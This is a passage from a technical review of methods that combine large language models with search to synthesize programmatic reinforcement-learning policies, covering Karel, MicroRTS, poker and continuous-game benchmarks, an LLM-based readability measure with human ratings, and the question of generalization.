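Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), at National Taiwan University and Microsoft, independently developed nearly the same method. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* describes their system, LLM-GS, which they tested mainly on Karel, the simulated robot on a grid. GPT-4 reads a description of the robot's world and the task, then writes programs for hill climbing to improve.

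Language models' training data contains far more Python than code in a DSL such as Karel's. LLM-GS therefore prompts the model to write in a restricted Python, without variables or extra functions, which a converter translates into the DSL. If the conversion fails, the system uses a DSL version that the model writes in the same reply. When GPT-4 wrote directly in the DSL, only 45% of its programs for the task StairClimber and 30% of those for Snake would run. Using Python as an intermediate step raised these figures to 89% and 99%, but the best return on Snake was 0.09 out of 1 either way.

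LS-LLM restarts every climb from one seed, whereas LLM-GS ranks the model's programs by return and uses them as seeds in turn. It also changes the number of neighbours, k, as the search goes on:

log₂ k = (1 − r) log₂ 32 + r log₂ 2048

Here r rises from 0 to 1 over a budget of a million program evaluations, so k grows from 32 to 2,048, reaching 256 when r is one half. Checking a few neighbours may be enough to repair a good seed, but a poor one needs a wider search. When k was fixed, 32 worked best on the CleanHouse task and 2,048 on DoorKey.

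On the DoorKey task, most earlier methods got stuck at half the reward. LLM-GS solved it within about 500,000 evaluations, while none of the baselines, including plain hill climbing, had converged after a million. In the printed example, GPT-4's program had the right two stages, finding the key and reaching the goal, but the robot navigated badly in both. Hill climbing kept the stages and repaired the navigation.

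These results support seeding more clearly than the LS-LLM experiments do. The Karel tasks have no opponent, so the lead cannot come from having a good starting policy for self-play. Liu and colleagues also ran the same hill climbing on DoorKey and CleanHouse, and it learned much more slowly when started from random programs, especially on DoorKey.

They also tried the model without search. GPT-4 revised its DoorKey programs for five rounds, writing 32 programs in each. Depending on the condition, the prompt included its earlier programs, their returns, or a step-by-step record of what the robot did. Progress levelled off within two rounds in every condition.

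### Programs as a source of parts

A program can be bad as a whole and still contain good lines. Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025), including Baier and Lelis, built *InnateCoder* on this idea. Before learning starts, InnateCoder collects 120 model-written programs for MicroRTS, or 100 for a Karel task, and cuts each one at every non-terminal in its syntax tree. The program "if b1 then c1 c2" yields five pieces: the whole program, b1, c1, c2 and "c1 c2".

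Many pieces do the same thing, so InnateCoder runs some of them to collect several hundred game states and records which action each piece chooses in each state. It keeps one piece for each distinct list of actions and drops pieces that cannot act, such as b1. The resulting library is like the one Moraes and Lelis used to avoid wasted edits, but building it doesn't require an earlier learning run.

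Hill climbing starts from a random program. When it replaces a branch, the new branch is random with probability 0.4 and a library piece of the right type with probability 0.6. The random branches matter because the library may not cover every useful program.

On four MicroRTS maps, with 30 runs of each system, InnateCoder often needed far fewer games than plain hill climbing. A library of pieces taken from random programs did worse than no library, so the benefit came from what the model had written. The best of the model's complete programs, used directly as a policy, did badly in every experiment. GPT-3.5 supplied pieces about as useful as GPT-4o's, which suggests that a weaker model is enough when the search needs only pieces of programs.

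Moraes and colleagues then played nine of InnateCoder's programs against the winners of three MicroRTS competitions: COAC and Mayari, which people wrote, and RAISocketAI, a neural network trained with more computing power than InnateCoder used. The table gives winning rates over the four maps.

| Source of the pieces | COAC | Mayari | RAISocketAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 71% | 36% | 54% |
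| Llama 3.1 | 44% | 58% | 70% | 57% |
| Both models | 70% | 46% | 73% | 63% |

The averages are good, but the results against single opponents vary a great deal for so few programs.

On Karel, with a budget of 100,000 episodes, InnateCoder matched or beat plain hill climbing on all ten tasks. It scored 1.00 against 0.59 on CleanHouse and 0.39 against 0.21 on Snake, but reached only 0.49 on DoorKey. Cutting up the programs may have destroyed the two-stage plan that helped LLM-GS, though InnateCoder also had a smaller budget and used a version of Karel where hitting a wall ends the run. The baselines did not include LS-LLM, so the experiments don't show whether a search gains more from pieces of programs or from a whole program as its seed.

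### The model as the author

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each best response in Python and makes all later changes to it, with no random edits to syntax trees. After each round of self-play, the system calculates an equilibrium mixture of the policies found so far, and the next program has to do well against that mixture.

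The simplest version accepts the model's first program. In "linear refinement", the model rewrites a losing program up to ten times, using the program's score as feedback. The most elaborate version uses AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a model modifies many programs in parallel and high-scoring programs are more likely to be modified again. Some search remains, but a language model proposes every change.

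Hennes and colleagues tested the system on 100-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game. The AlphaEvolve version averaged a return of 49.3 against three test opponents, and its worst result was a loss of 4.4 to an opponent that played an equilibrium strategy. Neural networks trained in a similar self-play scheme averaged 13.3 and lost 58.4 to the same opponent.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, played over 1,000 throws against 43 hand-written bots. Each system's overall score was its average return plus its worst return. Linear refinement scored 122.1 and the neural networks scored −532.1. A language model that chose every throw itself scored 126.0, but it needed 1,000 model calls per match, while a finished program needs none.

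Hennes and colleagues made one comparison that is relevant to LS-LLM, whose prompt shows only the latest opponent. The score of 122.1 came from prompts containing the code of the five opponents with the most weight in the mixture. When the prompt included only opponents above a minimum weight, which could leave just one, the score fell to −125.8. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the model then wrote programs too narrowly aimed at that opponent. But the scores varied widely between runs, and the difference was small or slightly reversed in the other versions they tried. LS-LLM can also repair such programs through hill climbing.

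### Dividing the work

In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (September 2026), Gumin, Liu and colleagues directly compared a model, a search and a combination of the two. They created 14 games, including chasing, hiding, dodgeball and football, in which characters move freely instead of from cell to cell. All the games use the same DSL.

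Their search uses enumeration instead of hill climbing. It builds every valid expression up to a given size, shortest first, and tests those that form a complete policy. To limit the number of expressions, the researchers wrote rules that exclude redundant forms. For example, "if not B then A else C" means the same as "if B then C else A", so the search discards the longer version, along with every larger program that would have contained it.

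The coding agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, which could write policies and test them in the game. In the combined method, called "agentic sketching", the agent writes a program with one gap and calls the search to fill it. The search tries all expressions that fit and returns the best of each size. The agent then keeps or changes the program's structure. Each method had 20 minutes per game. The scores below are relative to search alone.

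| Method | Average score | Policies tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.76 | 539 |
| Search | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | 171,000 |

Search alone beat the coding agent while running on a laptop processor. In one game, a mouse can press a button to make cheese appear. The search found a policy that presses the button until cheese fills the map and only then collects it, which saves trips back and forth, but the agent missed this policy. When Gumin and colleagues showed the agent the winning policies, it usually explained that it had viewed the task too narrowly and explored too little. These explanations may not give the real cause, but the agent did explore little, since it tested only a few hundred policies.

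The combination did not win every game. In dodgeball, it scored 9, while search alone scored 12. Neural networks, which trained for an average of 140 minutes per game, beat all the programs on average, mainly because of two games. In one of these, the DSL kept programs from pressing a button as fast as the network could.

Agentic sketching divides the work much as LS-LLM does, and this still helped with a model far stronger than GPT-3.5. But the result depends on the 20-minute limit and on a DSL that the researchers designed for search, and a coding agent with more time might do as well.

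Model-written programs can also help train neural network policies. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a policy for fetching a key, opening a door and picking up a box. They found that this policy still greatly sped up a network's learning after they replaced one or two of the policy's eight skills with random actions.

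### Measuring readability

Sadmine, Baier and Lelis did not measure whether people could read the programs LS-LLM produced. The best evidence on programs of this kind comes from *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis. They propose an automatic measure, the LINT score (LLM-based INTerpretability), and compare it with the judgements of 93 people.

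The score comes from three uses of GPT-4:

1. An "explainer" reads the program and describes the policy's behaviour in ordinary language.
2. A "verifier" checks that the description contains no programming jargon or line-by-line instructions. If it does, the explainer tries again.
3. A "reconstructor" sees the description and the DSL, but not the program, and writes a new program.

In its main form, the LINT score is the share of game states in which the original and the new program choose the same action, averaged over five attempts. A score of 1 means they always choose the same action. The assumption is that a program is interpretable if a plain description of its behaviour is enough to rebuild it.

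Bashir and colleagues first added code that did not change the programs' behaviour. With short additions, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.65 in MicroRTS and from 0.33 to 0.18 in Karel. With longer additions, it fell to 0.58 in MicroRTS and 0.09 in Karel.

They then recruited participants through two computing departments, 60 for MicroRTS and 33 for Karel. After a tutorial, the participants rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5 and picked the video they thought matched its behaviour. The programs came from ordinary hill climbing, without a language model. Each of the two MicroRTS programs also appeared in a version with useless code.

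| Program | LINT score | Rating | Correct video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karel, StairClimber | 0.93 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Karel, Maze | 0.63 | 4.03 | 69% |
| Karel, TopOff | 0.05 | 3.09 | 31% |
| Karel, FourCorners | 0.01 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Karel, Seeder | 0.02 | 2.53 | 66% |
| MicroRTS, program 1 | 0.75 | 3.90 | 56% |
| The same with useless code | 0.71 | 3.40 | 49% |
| MicroRTS, program 2 | 0.84 | 3.90 | 59% |
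| The same with useless code | 0.70 | 3.19 | 40% |

Programs in the same language, found by the same kind of search, clearly differ in how readable they are. Useless code significantly lowered the ratings, though the drop in correct video choices could be due to chance. Even without useless code, more than 40% of participants chose the wrong video for each MicroRTS program. Many of the participants were fairly new to programming.

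How well participants felt they understood a program also did not always match how well they understood it. TopOff had the best rating of the three harder Karel programs, but fewer than a third of participants identified its video. Seeder had the worst rating, but participants identified its video much more often, perhaps because the wrong answers were easy to rule out, as some of them reported.

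The LINT score's correlation with people's ratings was 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS. Its correlation with correct video choices was only 0.20 for Karel and 0.13 for MicroRTS. When Bashir and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the programs directly, its ratings had almost no correlation with people's for Karel and a slightly negative one for MicroRTS. LINT therefore seems able to separate clear programs from confusing ones, but not to rank similar ones. The human evidence covers only nine programs.

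### Whether programs generalize better

The other main reason to use programmatic policies is that they should cope better with new situations. Rajabpour and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks do not show this, because earlier comparisons put neural networks at an avoidable disadvantage.

In the car-racing simulator, networks had crashed on new tracks that programs could complete. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks drove too fast, so they changed the reward to put less weight on speed. Only 13 of 30 networks then learned to complete the easier training track, and of those, 76% finished one new track and 69% another. Only 4 of 15 learned the harder training track, but all 4 finished both of its test tracks.

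In Karel, a simple network given the same limited view as the programs, plus its own last action, was trained on small grids and then solved four of five tasks perfectly on grids of 100 × 100 cells.

They leave open whether programs have an advantage, and propose looking for one in tasks that need a data structure such as a queue. In a maze with few walls, a system that evolves programs with a language model produced a standard search algorithm that works on a grid of any size. The neural networks failed even on the small grid. This was a single run, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells.

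### Names, comments and random edits

If programs do not reliably generalize better, the case for them depends more on readability. Language models might help make programs readable, because they learned from code that people wrote for other people. The coded-names experiment suggests that meaningful names helped GPT-3.5 write useful programs, and such names should also help a human reader. But this is an inference, since none of these studies tested whether programs are easier to read when the search starts from a model-written one.

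Even if the seed is clear, the final program may be hard to read, because hill climbing selects programs only by their score. A new branch can add useless lines along with a useful one, and a later edit can make an earlier line pointless without removing it. The same kind of clutter lowered the MicroRTS programs' ratings by half a point or more.

Clear command names alone don't make a policy easy to read. One MicroRTS policy printed in the InnateCoder paper uses plain commands such as "harvest" and "attack", but seven of its 14 lines are the loop header "for(Unit u)". Nested loops change which commands take priority, so a reader has to work through the nesting to find out what a unit will do.

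Limiting program length should make programs easier to read. Liu and colleagues capped Karel programs at 44 symbols, and Gumin and colleagues' search tries short programs first. Its expressions never exceeded size 30, while the coding agent's reached 163. Neither group asked people to read the results.

Programs can be unclear even when the model makes the edits. Hennes and colleagues call their commented programs interpretable based on their own reading. The comment at the top of their best poker program describes a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent. But the bot's setup code doesn't create this parameter, and the function that is supposed to adapt it, according to its comment, only records which player the bot is. The bot chooses the action with the highest estimated value. The comment at the top may be left over from an earlier version, and a reader who trusts it will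 misunderstand how the bot plays.
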